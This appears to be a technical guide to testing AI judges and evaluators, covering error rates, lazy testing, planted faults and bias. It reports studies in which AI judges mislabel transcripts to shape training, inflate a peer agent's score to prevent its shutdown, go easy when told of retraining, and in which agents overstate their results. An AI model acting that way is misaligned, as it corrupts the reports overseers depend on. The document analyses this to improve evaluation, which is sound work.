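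Someone who only needs to know whether an agent is good enough can adjust the threshold instead, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes. If 5% of the work is bad, this judge will reject 5.05% of all the work, and if 10% is bad, it will reject 6.1%. A buyer who tolerates 5% bad work would have to tell those two rejection rates apart.

Comparing two agents is riskier still. In one case in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval far from zero. The judge was much worse at evaluating Gemma's answers, for which the sum of the two rates minus one was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each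 model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. The paper advises reporting both rates for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim if the rates differ between models.

Jain and colleagues also used expert labels for some of the models to jointly estimate the quality of each model's feedback and the error rates of all 14 judges. With labels for five of the six models, the estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 points on average. Most of the six were about equally good, so guessing the average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points. The method assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next, which the biology example contradicts.

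### Keeping the estimates plausible

With few labels, a correction for the judge's errors can depend on error rates that are barely plausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) allows only rates that the labels make reasonably likely. Suppose a random sample of 200 labelled pieces contains 20 bad ones, and the judge caught 5 of them. The method then restricts the catch rate to between about 0.17 and 0.38, a range with a 75% chance of containing the true value. It restricts the share of good work the judge rejects in the same way. Within those ranges, it picks the combination of error rates and true score that best fits all the labels and verdicts.

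In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, roughly as much as adding 10% more labels would. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and setting separate ranges for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The method also introduces a small bias, which can persist with more data if the ranges are wrong. In that case, methods without these ranges may be better once labels are plentiful.

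### When the experts disagree

All these calculations treat the expert labels as correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that people agree or have a rule for settling their differences, and Jain and colleagues leave the problem to future work. Even a few wrong labels can greatly distort the results when bad work is rare. Suppose experts randomly mislabel 5% of 1,000 pieces, of which 100 are bad. They will call 140 pieces bad, and 45 of those will be good. A perfect judge would pass those 45, so its measured catch rate would be only 68%.

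Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied a benchmark made of sentence pairs. The benchmark's creators consider one sentence in each pair acceptable English. For example, they preferred "James is pleasant to flee from" to "James is apt to flee from", but half of the people who judged this pair disagreed. About 20 people judged each of 348 pairs, and in 19 pairs (5.5%) the creators' choice did not get a majority. A panel of three recent models, including GPT-6 Luna, flagged only 1.7% of the pairs.

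| | Agreement with the majority of the other people | Share of rejected labels caught |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Five people, by majority | 93.4% | 44% |
| Three models, by majority | 94.9% | 11% |

The models agreed with the majority more often than five people did, but caught far fewer of the labels that people rejected. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in older models. The difference here is based on only nineteen pairs, and it was narrower in a larger set in Quebec French, where the models caught 39% and one person caught 50%.

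A rejected label doesn't prove that an item is faulty, since people may speak different dialects or find both sentences acceptable. A single person also caught fewer than half of the labels that the others rejected, so one person's verdicts are a poor substitute for ground truth on such questions. It is better to have several people label each case independently, keep their individual verdicts, and compare both the judge and each person with the group in the same way. The user can then report the catch rate separately for cases on which everyone agreed. If people remain divided after discussing a case, it may have no correct verdict, and counting the judge's answer as an error would be arbitrary.

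Rechecking only the cases where the judge disagrees with the label can correct labels only in the judge's favor, and it misses the mistakes that the judge and the label share. Deleting the disputed cases can be worse. Tang and Qu scored ten smaller language models on the English and French pairs, then removed every pair that one of the judges had flagged. The scores rose by 5.6 points because the judge had often flagged pairs that people found sound and the smaller models got wrong.

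## Testing for an evaluator that does too little

Expert labels can show that a judge misses three quarters of the bad work, but not whether it couldn't find those faults or didn't try. An evaluator is *lazy* if it has the means to find a fault but stops before finding it. This definition concerns only behaviour, so it applies to people and programs as well as to judges. In the formula for the catch rate, laziness is a low *e*, the chance that the evaluator looks properly.

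### More time, or an instruction to look

You can tell laziness from incapacity by running the evaluator again on the same work with either more time or instructions on what to examine. Suppose the hall judge passes the application after a glance at the front page. If it finds the double booking once the committee tells it to test every feature as two different visitors, it could have found it the first time. If it follows the instruction, makes both bookings and still reports nothing wrong, it lacks some ability the task requires.

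Wording the instruction as "check for double bookings" also gives the judge an idea it may not have had. The committee should give the same instruction with a sound application too, because a judge that expects a fault may report one that isn't there.

In *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 95 faults in 20 web applications to measure at what stage evaluators miss faults. They gave AI agents up to 300 actions, such as clicks and keystrokes, to explore each application and report whatever was wrong, without a list of things to test. The best agent, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running the model Opus 5.5, found 69 faults. It missed 5 of the other 26 because it never reached the relevant part of the application. For another 11, it reached the right part but never did what would have triggered the fault. It triggered the remaining 10 but didn't report them.

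Some of the other agents' misses seem to come from too little effort. One application converted 421 to the Roman numeral CDXX, which is 420. An agent tested 421, noted that the converter "works normally", and moved on. It could almost certainly have produced the right numeral, but it didn't compare that with the one on the screen. In another application, the "Create" button stopped working once the user typed anything into the search box. None of the six models that Wang and colleagues ran in a simpler harness found this fault, mostly because they never tried the button during a search.

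More time helped less than one might expect. When Wang and colleagues let the agents continue to 500 actions, Claude Code found about 3 more faults, and Opus 5.5 in the simpler harness found about 10 beyond the 40 it had already found.

More reasoning is an even less reliable remedy. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested judges that look for omissions in AI-written clinical notes. Splitting the check into two stages improved the results, but the researchers suspected that the improvement came from the extra reasoning they had allowed in the new version. When they reran that version without reasoning on the same 38 pairs of notes, it scored 0.828, compared with 0.813 with reasoning, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. It also cost less than a quarter as much. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), agents set to a higher effort level check their own work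 more, but their results don't reliably improve. In *VerifierBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to check agents' work, and more reasoning made these programs better on coding tasks but worse on tasks about the state of an environment.

An evaluator that misses a fault even after getting more time may still be able to find it, since it could have spent the extra time on something else. Telling the evaluator where to look is a clearer test of whether it can find the fault.

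### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

The best-known description of an evaluator that does too little comes from Rajasekaran (2026), an engineer who built one and then tried to correct it. *Harness design for long-running application development*, a post published by Anthropic, describes a system of three agents that builds whole applications from a request of one to four sentences. A planner expands the request into a specification, a generator writes the application one feature at a time, and an evaluator operates the running application in a browser, as a user would, and checks its database.

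Before the generator starts on a stage, it and the evaluator agree in writing on what the finished stage must do. The evaluator then scores the work on several criteria, and the stage fails if any score is below the threshold. The generator then receives a description of what went wrong and tries again.

The first evaluator, running on Claude Opus 4.5, tested superficially and rarely tried unusual cases, so it missed subtler faults. It also found real problems, decided they weren't serious, and approved the work. Only the superficial testing is laziness as defined here. Approving work despite a known fault lowers *r*, the chance that an evaluator rejects work after finding a fault, and may come from favouring the subject.

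Rajasekaran corrected both habits by reading the evaluator's logs, looking for where its judgement differed from his own, and rewriting its instructions accordingly. After several rounds, he found its grading reasonable. For one stage of work on a program for making video games, the agreement listed 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The evaluator found, for example, that a tool meant to fill a rectangle with tiles placed them only at the start and end of the drag.

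A single agent given the same request took 20 minutes, cost $9, and produced a game in which nothing responded to the controls. The full system took six hours, cost $200, and produced a playable game. That game still had small layout problems, some awkward interactions, and undiscovered bugs in deeply nested features that the evaluator hadn't tested thoroughly.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the division into stages and had the evaluator check the application only at the end. On tasks that the new model could do reliably alone, the evaluator was an unnecessary expense, but it was still useful on harder ones. In a music program that took almost four hours and about $125 to build, the evaluator found that the recording button switched on and off but recorded nothing. Its three rounds of checking cost about $10.

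An evaluator's value depends on how many faults there are to catch. If a generator leaves a serious fault in 30 of 100 applications, an evaluator that catches half of them stops 15 bad applications. If a better generator leaves a serious fault in only 2 of 100, the same evaluator stops 1 and costs just as much to run.

This is one engineer's report, not a controlled experiment. The $9 and $200 runs differed in the planner and the division into stages as well as in the evaluator, so comparing them doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. Rajasekaran doesn't report what share of defects the evaluator caught before or after the tuning, and he alone decided whether its judgement had improved. The account is good evidence that a capable model can test superficially even with the right tools, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how much the new instructions helped.

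### Tests that stop where their author stopped

A program doesn't get tired, but it checks only what its author thought to include. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compared test suites with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task, and METR ran the agent's work through the original developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see.

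The agent's attempts passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and concluded that the project could accept none of them without substantial further work, although four had passed every test.

| Problem found by reviewers | Attempts that passed the tests (4) | Attempts that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
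| Too few tests for the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems of code quality | 50% | 64% |

The tests did fairly well at their intended job of checking the main function, since only one of the four passing attempts got it wrong. Other problems were about as common in passing attempts as in failing ones, so the tests did not help detect them. METR roughly estimated that a person would have needed another 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt acceptable.

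Only some of this is avoidable. A test suite that omits formatting checks does less than it could, because standard programs can find formatting errors in seconds. But an ordinary test suite can't test whether documentation is good, and more time wouldn't help with either problem.

Four attempts is a very small sample, the model is old, and METR's researchers reviewed the work instead of the projects' maintainers. A larger study by METR (2026) avoids some of these weaknesses. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them, so their judgments were an inconsistent standard. After adjustment for this, about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests were still not good enough to accept.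 The newest model in that study dates from 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments.

### When the judge looked and still approved

A judge can examine the work and still pass an obvious fault. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running AI systems that review contracts and rate software. In one project, a judge rated 54 collections of code from 1 to 5, and Wahi compared its ratings with reference scores. One program would eventually crash because it reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it. The judge praised the program's conventional style and gave it 4 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1.

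Another program contained passwords in plain text and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it a 4 as well and praised its error handling as defensive. Wahi argues that the judge had examined the code that discards errors and mistaken a defect for a strength, so the failure was not inattention. More time or an instruction to be careful wouldn't have corrected it. The judge's written reasons help to distinguish this failure from laziness, because a lazy judge doesn't mention the faulty code at all.

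An evaluator that lists many complaints isn't necessarily diligent either. In a contract review, an agent correctly flagged an illegal three-year term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed the agent's work because the agent hadn't also flagged a stray semicolon.

Wahi tried to improve the code judge by rewriting its instructions. With the original instructions, the judge's score matched the reference score exactly for 25 of the 54 collections. Stricter definitions, score caps for particular defects, and a requirement to verify step by step left the number of matches between 23 and 25. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised the number to 28. Wahi considers this the only change that worked, but each version was run only once, and a gain of 3 collections could easily be chance.

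The paper acknowledges its other weaknesses. Human experts scored only 15 of the 54 collections, and a model adjusted to agree with those experts scored the rest. All the systems used a single family of models, and nobody outside the company can repeat the work. A version of the judge tuned on 15 collections matched the reference scores on 80% of those, but on only 52% of the full set. Anyone who tunes a judge by reading its logs should therefore keep some cases out of the tuning and use them only to test the result.

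### Planting faults at several depths

The most direct way to test whether an evaluator does too little is to plant faults at different depths, where a deeper fault takes more work to find. In this invented example, the hall committee makes 100 copies of a working booking application and puts one fault in each, with 20 faults at each of five depths. The judge examines every copy three times, starting afresh each time. The table shows how many faults it reports.

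| What it takes to find the fault | Usual instructions | Three times as long | Told which feature to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the front page | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| One action, such as pressing a dead button | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| Several actions in order, such as cancelling a booking and making it again | 7 | 9 | 18 |
| Two visitors using the application at once | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Knowledge the judge doesn't have, such as the hall's fire regulations | 1 | 1 | 2 |

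The relevant comparison is between the columns within each row. With two visitors, the judge finds 3 faults on its own and 17 when it knows where to look, so it can find most of them but usually doesn't look. Its ability, *a*, is roughly 17/20, or 0.85, and *e* is roughly 3/17, or about 0.18. In the last row the instruction makes almost no difference, so the judge needs the regulations rather than encouragement. The middle column suggests that the judge isn't short of time, because it stops early even when it could continue.

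The table suggests adding "test each feature as two visitors, and undo every action once" to the usual instructions. This is much cheaper than buying a stronger model, which a user might do after seeing only the total for those instructions, 46 faults out of 100. Each row covers only 20 faults, so the figures are approximate.

"Depth" should mean how much checking a fault requires, not its distance from the starting page. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Code caught 74% of the faults at least three actions from the starting page and 72% of the others, so distance hardly mattered. But it caught 4 of the 8 faults that became visible only on a different screen from the action that caused them, compared with 75% of the rest. Eight faults are too few for a precise estimate, though most of the other agents also did worst on faults of this kind.

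Making the faults takes work. Wang and colleagues had a model write each one, based on patterns from real bug fixes, then ran the same actions on a clean copy and a faulty copy to confirm that the difference was visible. People checked the 103 faults that passed this test and rejected 8. The user also has to keep the faulty copies separate from the real application, and make new ones after tuning the judge's instructions on the old ones.

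### Making the evaluator show its work

Planted faults can reveal that a judge does too little, but they don't prevent it. One way to prevent it is to require specific evidence for every criterion instead of a general verdict, such as the database record after both visitors have tried to book. Someone still has to check that the evidence is sufficient. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a common error was to accept partial evidence as proof that the work fully met a requirement. Judges also made the opposite error of inventing requirements.

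Where a program can read the result directly, it is better to use one. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two evaluators on 120 computer tasks. One was a judge that chose which steps of the agent's log to inspect and could ask for more screenshots. The other was a program that read the final state of the software. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 95 tasks, and the program agreed with them on 113. However, someone has to write such a program for each kind of task.

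The harness can also record what the evaluator exercised: which pages it opened, which buttons it pressed, and whether it ever used a second browser. This takes very little work, and the record should come from the browser's log rather than the evaluator's own account. But an evaluator that covers more of an application doesn't necessarily find more of its faults. In the simpler harness of Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash saw 74% of the elements in the applications and found 25% of the faults, while Opus 5.5 saw 69% and found 42%. The record is more useful if the evaluator also has to write down what it expects before each action and what happened afterward. The agent with the Roman numerals would then have had to write CDXXI before it saw CDXX.

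Some evidence supports making this comparison a separate step. *GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 508 faults in Android applications. Coding agents triggered 86% of the faults on average but reported only 51%. Chen and colleagues then gave three other agents a component that examines each screen and response for faults, and one of these agents went from reporting 41% of the faults to reporting 71%. The component was designed to work from written criteria for correct behaviour, so some of the gain may come from better information rather than more careful checking.

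Hard thresholds help when a judge finds a fault but passes the work anyway. The judge records whether each requirement is met, and a program fails the work if the judge marks any as unmet, whatever its overall verdict on the application. The rule has to be in the program, since the score caps that Wahi wrote into the judge's instructions had no clear effect. A threshold can't help if the judge misses the fault or records a faulty feature as working.

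Thresholds also reject more good work. If an evaluator wrongly fails a sound feature 1% of the time, and its errors are independent, a perfect application with 27 criteria will fail

$$1 - 0.99^{27} \approx 24\%$$

of the time. At 5% it will fail three times in four. The user can limit the damage by keeping the list to requirements that really matter, and by having the judge repeat any check that fails before the work goes back to the generator.

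The order of the checks affects how much compute they use. In one of Wahi's runs, the models that diagnosed problems, proposed changes and reviewed them used about 15,000 tokens, while testing the system on 100 cases used about 45 million. Simple mechanical checks use almost no compute, so they should come first. But testing the system exposed the worst errors. Six changes that an AI reviewer had read and approved made the system perform worse when it ran, and one of them cut its success rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

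## Testing for an evaluator that favours its subject

A judge that finds the double booking and still passes the application has a low *r* in the formula for the catch rate. More time or a better browser wouldn't fix this weakness.

One possible reason is that the evaluator favours its subject. It may favour its own work, or work that resembles its own, such as the output of another model from the same company. It may also favour a subject that a negative verdict would harm. A related weakness is *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with people to please them. An evaluator is sycophantic toward its subject if it adopts the subject's opinion of the work.

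### Changing the story and keeping the work

To test for favour, the user takes a fixed set of work, changes only what the evaluator knows about the subject or the consequences, and compares the verdicts. The quality of the work can't explain a difference, because the work is the same. The size of the effect is the *verdict shift*:

$$\Delta V = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(v_i^{\text{changed}} - v_i^{\text{neutral}}\right)$$

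where *v* is 1 if the evaluator rejects piece *i* and 0 if it passes it. A negative shift means that the evaluator became more lenient.

Suppose the committee has 100 booking applications with known faults. The judge sees each one twice, once with neutral instructions and once with an added sentence saying that the developer will withdraw the agent if it scores badly. It rejects 60 applications with the neutral instructions and 50 with the added sentence, a shift of −10 points. Fourteen verdicts change from reject to pass, and four change from pass to reject. If the sentence had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. This comparison, called McNemar's test, ignores the 82 verdicts that stay the same.

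Two more conditions make the result easier to interpret. In one, the committee adds an irrelevant sentence of similar length, since any extra text might affect the judge. In the other, it reverses the consequence, so that a good score leads to withdrawal. A judge biased towards sparing the agent should then become stricter.

### A sentence about retraining

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tried adding such sentences. They finalised a set of 1,520 chatbot answers before judging began. Some were safe and helpful, some were refusals, some were openly harmful, and the rest were subtly harmful or misleading. One of the subtle ones accurately described which household cleaners react with each other but left out the safety advice.

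Three judges marked every answer as safe or unsafe under four framings, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The neutral framing mentioned no consequences. In the other three, the judges were told that low-scoring models would be retrained, that they would be permanently withdrawn, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

The subtly harmful answers produced the largest shifts. The table gives the share of these answers that each judge marked as unsafe on HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful content.

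| Judge | Neutral | Low scores lead to retraining | Low scores lead to withdrawal | High scores lead to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The largest drop, from 33.1% to 23.3%, came with the promise of deployment, which should have made a careful judge stricter. On openly harmful answers, no judge's detection rate changed by more than 5.3 points, and in some cases the judge became stricter.

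Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons on two safety benchmarks showed either no shift or a lenient one, but their full tables show 56 (46 lenient and 10 unchanged). The effect is clear on HarmBench, with 30 lenient shifts and 3 strict ones, but less so on WildGuard, with 16 lenient and 13 strict. In 21 of the 46 lenient cases, the answers were safe or were refusals, so leniency made the verdicts more accurate.

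The paper puts the probability of such a lopsided result arising by chance at less than one in a thousand, but this assumes the 72 comparisons are independent. The three framings share one neutral run, so a judge that happened to be strict in that run would look lenient in all three. Combining the framings leaves 22 groups with a net shift, 17 of them toward leniency. A split that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 120 tries, and even this overstates the evidence, because all three judges read the same answers. The shift toward leniency is probably real, at least on HarmBench.

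The cause is less certain, because the experiment did not test an irrelevant sentence for comparison, and on average the promise of deployment made the judges about as lenient as the threat of withdrawal. Perhaps any extra text about a safety programme would have had the same effect.

One of the judges, the DeepSeek-R1 version, writes out its reasoning. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of its judgments for signs that it had considered the consequences and found none. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't expose this bias. But they searched for keywords, which could miss reasoning about the consequences that used other words. Their list also included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production". Finding neither in thousands of discussions of harmful content is surprising, so the search may have been faulty. All three judges are also open models that are now well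 out of date.

### Labels that decide what a model learns

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used much newer judges and did reverse the consequence. The judges read 18 transcripts in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. In some, the operator wanted help with a system for surveilling citizens. The judges only had to say whether the model had followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

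In the standard version, the prompt added that developers would use non-compliant transcripts to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the prompt said instead that developers would discourage the *compliant* behaviour, the figure fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. Both versions added text to the prompt, so a reaction to extra text regardless of its content can't explain these drops.

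In the transcripts that Lynch and colleagues quote, the judges' written reasoning revealed the bias. The judges acknowledged the refusal, named the effect on training, and changed the label because of that effect. A user who reads the reasoning may therefore catch some cases of favouritism, but can't rely on it to catch them all.

These judges seem to have favoured a kind of behaviour more than a particular model. Judges from other companies gave the wrong label in 1 to 14% of the standard calls. That comparison is unfair to the Claude models, because the researchers selected transcripts about issues that Claude models often treat as morally important. Another set of transcripts might have revealed a bias in the other judges.

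### A colleague below the threshold

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to score another AI agent's work at a fictional company. The company would shut the agent down if its score fell below a threshold, and the work was bad enough that an honest score would fall below it. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that models inflated the scores to keep the other agent running, although nobody had asked them to protect it.

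The set-up makes it hard to say how often this would happen elsewhere. Before scoring, the model could read a record of its past collaboration with the other agent, including a trust score out of ten. Few real evaluations would give a judge such a record, and it may have prompted the model to role-play a loyal colleague. According to Kahn, the researchers list role-playing among several possible explanations.

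*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on LessWrong, found the wider pattern in the same direction but did not reproduce its size. In a version that replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. The cause therefore looks more like a general reluctance to give verdicts that seriously harm their subject than a special loyalty among AI systems.

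### Judging its own answers

Changing what the judge knows isn't enough to test for favour toward its own work, because a model may respond to its own style even if nobody tells it who the author is. The user can instead hold the work fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. The measure of self-preference for an answer is

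$$D = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from its author}$$

Each of the eight models ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The places in this table follow from the published averages for four of the models.

| Model | Average place from the other judges | Average place from itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
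| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.3 |

A simpler test would count how often each judge prefers its own answer to a rival's, but this can confuse bias with better answers. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer 99.4% of the time and would appear the most biased, but the other judges also ranked its answers best. Qwen 3.5 preferred its own only 30.2% of the time and would appear less biased, although it still ranked its answers higher than the other judges did. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier research for this confusion, since a model that is far better than its rival may be right to prefer its own output every time.

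The other seven judges aren't ground truth either, and doctors have not finished reviewing the answers. A model's verdicts might differ from theirs because it applies a different and perhaps better standard for a good answer. But whatever the reason, a developer choosing among these models would get a different ranking depending on which one was the judge.

Favour toward similar work is harder to isolate. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family (models from the same developer) an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. One of those two answers was the judge's own, so Ansari and colleagues can't say how much judges favoured the other model's answer.

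### Style, and the words "your own"

When Ansari and colleagues showed the models' names on a sample of 200 questions, the average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding names therefore does almost nothing to remove self-preference. The judges may be responding to style, formatting or the kind of evidence an answer uses.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with an experiment that removed differences in style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, then judged the selections. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, self-preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

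Labels had a much larger effect. Chae and colleagues took selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each one either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The judges' own selections averaged 4.92 with the first label and 4.50 with the second. Other models' selections averaged 4.91 and 4.48, so the true author made almost no difference. Compared with no label, the first label raised scores and the second lowered them, so a judge can also be unfair to work labelled as another model's.

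This seems to conflict with the small effect of names in the medical study. One explanation may be that "your own" directly identifies the model as the author, while "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the model recognises the name as its own. The tasks also differ a great deal, and Chae and colleagues chose subjective ones because bias tends to show more clearly in them.

Grading against a list of criteria doesn't solve the problem of self-preference. Ansari and colleagues found about as much of it with a list as without one. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found it when judges marked each criterion separately. The bias was stronger for outputs the judge recognised as its own, especially on programming problems.

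### The agent's own account

An agent that reports on its own work is also an evaluator. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a method for training models that would match a recent human invention they had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both agents overstated their results in their write-ups.

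Epoch AI measured the gains itself, so the exaggeration didn't affect the scores. A judge that had only the write-ups might have accepted the exaggerated claims. The agents may have exaggerated because they favoured their own work, or because they misunderstood their results. Giving the same results to a fresh copy of the model, presented as someone else's work, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

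The hall committee can test its judge for sycophancy by keeping the application fixed, rewriting the agent's summary and checking whether the verdict changes. One version might say "Bookings are fully reliable and ready for use", and another "This application takes bookings". The summaries should differ only in confidence, because if one admitted that nobody had tried two visitors at once, it would point the judge to a possible fault and could reasonably change the verdict. This test matters because judges in an earlier study were more suspicious of agents that admitted failure than of agents that falsely reported success.

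### Hiding names and consequences

The easiest remedy is to remove the author's name, the agent's opinion of its work and any mention of the verdict's consequences from what the judge reads. This stops labels such as "your own" from affecting the verdict, but the judge can still see the style of the work.

A judge may also infer the consequences. When Lynch and colleagues deleted the sentence about training, Claude Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 27.8% of the time. The prompt still described the judge as part of a training pipeline, which may have been enough of a clue. But the reasoning they inspected pointed instead to a loophole in the instructions, with judges arguing that a model which refused a harmful request had complied with a higher rule.

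A stricter definition, which counted a refusal as non-compliant even when the reasons were ethical, closed most of that loophole. With the original consequence restored, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but three quarters of its replies contained no valid label, mostly because it declined to give one. This is still an improvement, since a user can send an unlabelled case to somebody else but won't notice a confident wrong label.

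Lynch and colleagues also added an official option to decline, while keeping the looser definition. The Claude judges mostly used that option and never gave the correct label. Several still gave the wrong label, in 4.4 to 26.7% of calls.

Sometimes the consequences should affect the verdict, because a fault that is tolerable in a hall booking application may be unacceptable in a hospital's. The user can then write the stricter requirement into the criteria, or set a higher pass mark in the scoring program, without telling the judge what will happen to the agent.

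### A judge from another family

When several models are both subjects and judges, the user can prevent them from favouring their own answers by leaving each model out of the panel that scores its work. If the model stays in, a self-preference of 1.22 places moves its average rank by about 0.4 places on a panel of three and 0.15 on a panel of eight. Leaving it out means each subject faces a slightly different panel, so the user has to check that the panels are about equally strict.

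A model's family isn't always obvious. The DeepSeek-R1 version that Gupta and colleagues used is a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so it is related to both of the other judges in their experiment. An outside judge may also be less capable than the one it replaces, and models from different companies can still share errors. A judge from a different family can still be influenced by the consequences of its verdicts, as all three judges in *Context Over Content* were.

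### Asking for scepticism

A user can also tell the judge to be strict, as Rajasekaran did with Anthropic's lenient testing agent. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) measured the effect of more detailed instructions, though not specifically of instructions to be suspicious. Ten models judged 600 answers to very difficult questions and were shown the correct answers. The shortest prompt contained a minimal instruction, and the longest added principles for deciding, a step-by-step procedure and more examples.

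The study measures leniency as the share of a judge's *errors* in which it passes a wrong answer. That share fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, and it fell for nine of the ten models. Using less reasoning made no significant difference.

The detailed prompt made the judges stricter but hardly changed their accuracy. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, which means about 21 errors in 600 answers. If both prompts led to the same number of errors, the short one produced about 17 false passes and 4 false rejections, and the detailed one about 11 and 10. A user who mainly wants to avoid accepting bad work may still prefer the detailed prompt.

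A leniency of 50% isn't necessarily the right target either. Suppose 400 of the 600 answers are wrong, and a judge misjudges 3.5% of the right answers and 3.5% of the wrong ones. It will pass 14 wrong answers and reject 7 right ones, a leniency of 67%, although it favours neither verdict.

The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. On questions where at least 90% but not all of the judge designs agreed, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false pass, while three other models made only false rejections. Another Gemini model had written all the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash could have been favouring its own model family. The study can't rule out general leniency, because it had no answers from other families for comparison. The labels are uncertain too, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff based most of them on agreement among the judges.

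### When the judge becomes too harsh

Stricter instructions can replace one kind of error with another, so the user has to test them on good work as well as bad. In this invented example, the hall committee tries three sets of instructions on applications with known verdicts, then works out what results each would give on 1,000 new applications, of which 100 are faulty.

| Instructions | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Faulty applications passed | Sound applications rejected |
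|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 50% | 50 | 45 |
| Sceptical | 90% | 75% | 25 | 90 |
| Very sceptical | 70% | 78% | 22 | 270 |

The acceptance rate plus the catch rate, minus one, rises from 0.45 to 0.65 with the sceptical instructions, so the judge has become better at telling good applications from bad. With the very sceptical instructions, this figure falls back to 0.48, because the judge rejects only 3 more faulty applications than with the sceptical instructions, but 180 more sound ones.

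Each time the committee changes the instructions, it can run the old and new versions on the same applications and ask an expert to check a sample of those that went from pass to reject. If most of the sampled applications are sound, the new version is probably too harsh. This check is quick and doesn't need a large new set of labels, but it can't find faults that both versions miss.

The judge's complaints are another clue. A judge under pressure to find faults may report a double booking that nobody can reproduce, or fail the whole application over a misaligned button.

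## Checking the harness

The hall committee now has a judge that can find a double booking, looks for one, and rejects any application that allows it. To compare several new agents, the committee installs their applications on an old laptop whose disk is full, so none of them can save a booking. The judge tests each application by making a booking, sees the booking disappear, and correctly reports that the application doesn't work. Every agent therefore fails, including one that wrote a good application.

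More tests of the judge wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the judge made no mistake. The committee could have found it in a few minutes by installing an application it already knew to be sound.

### What thirty faulty tasks do to a score

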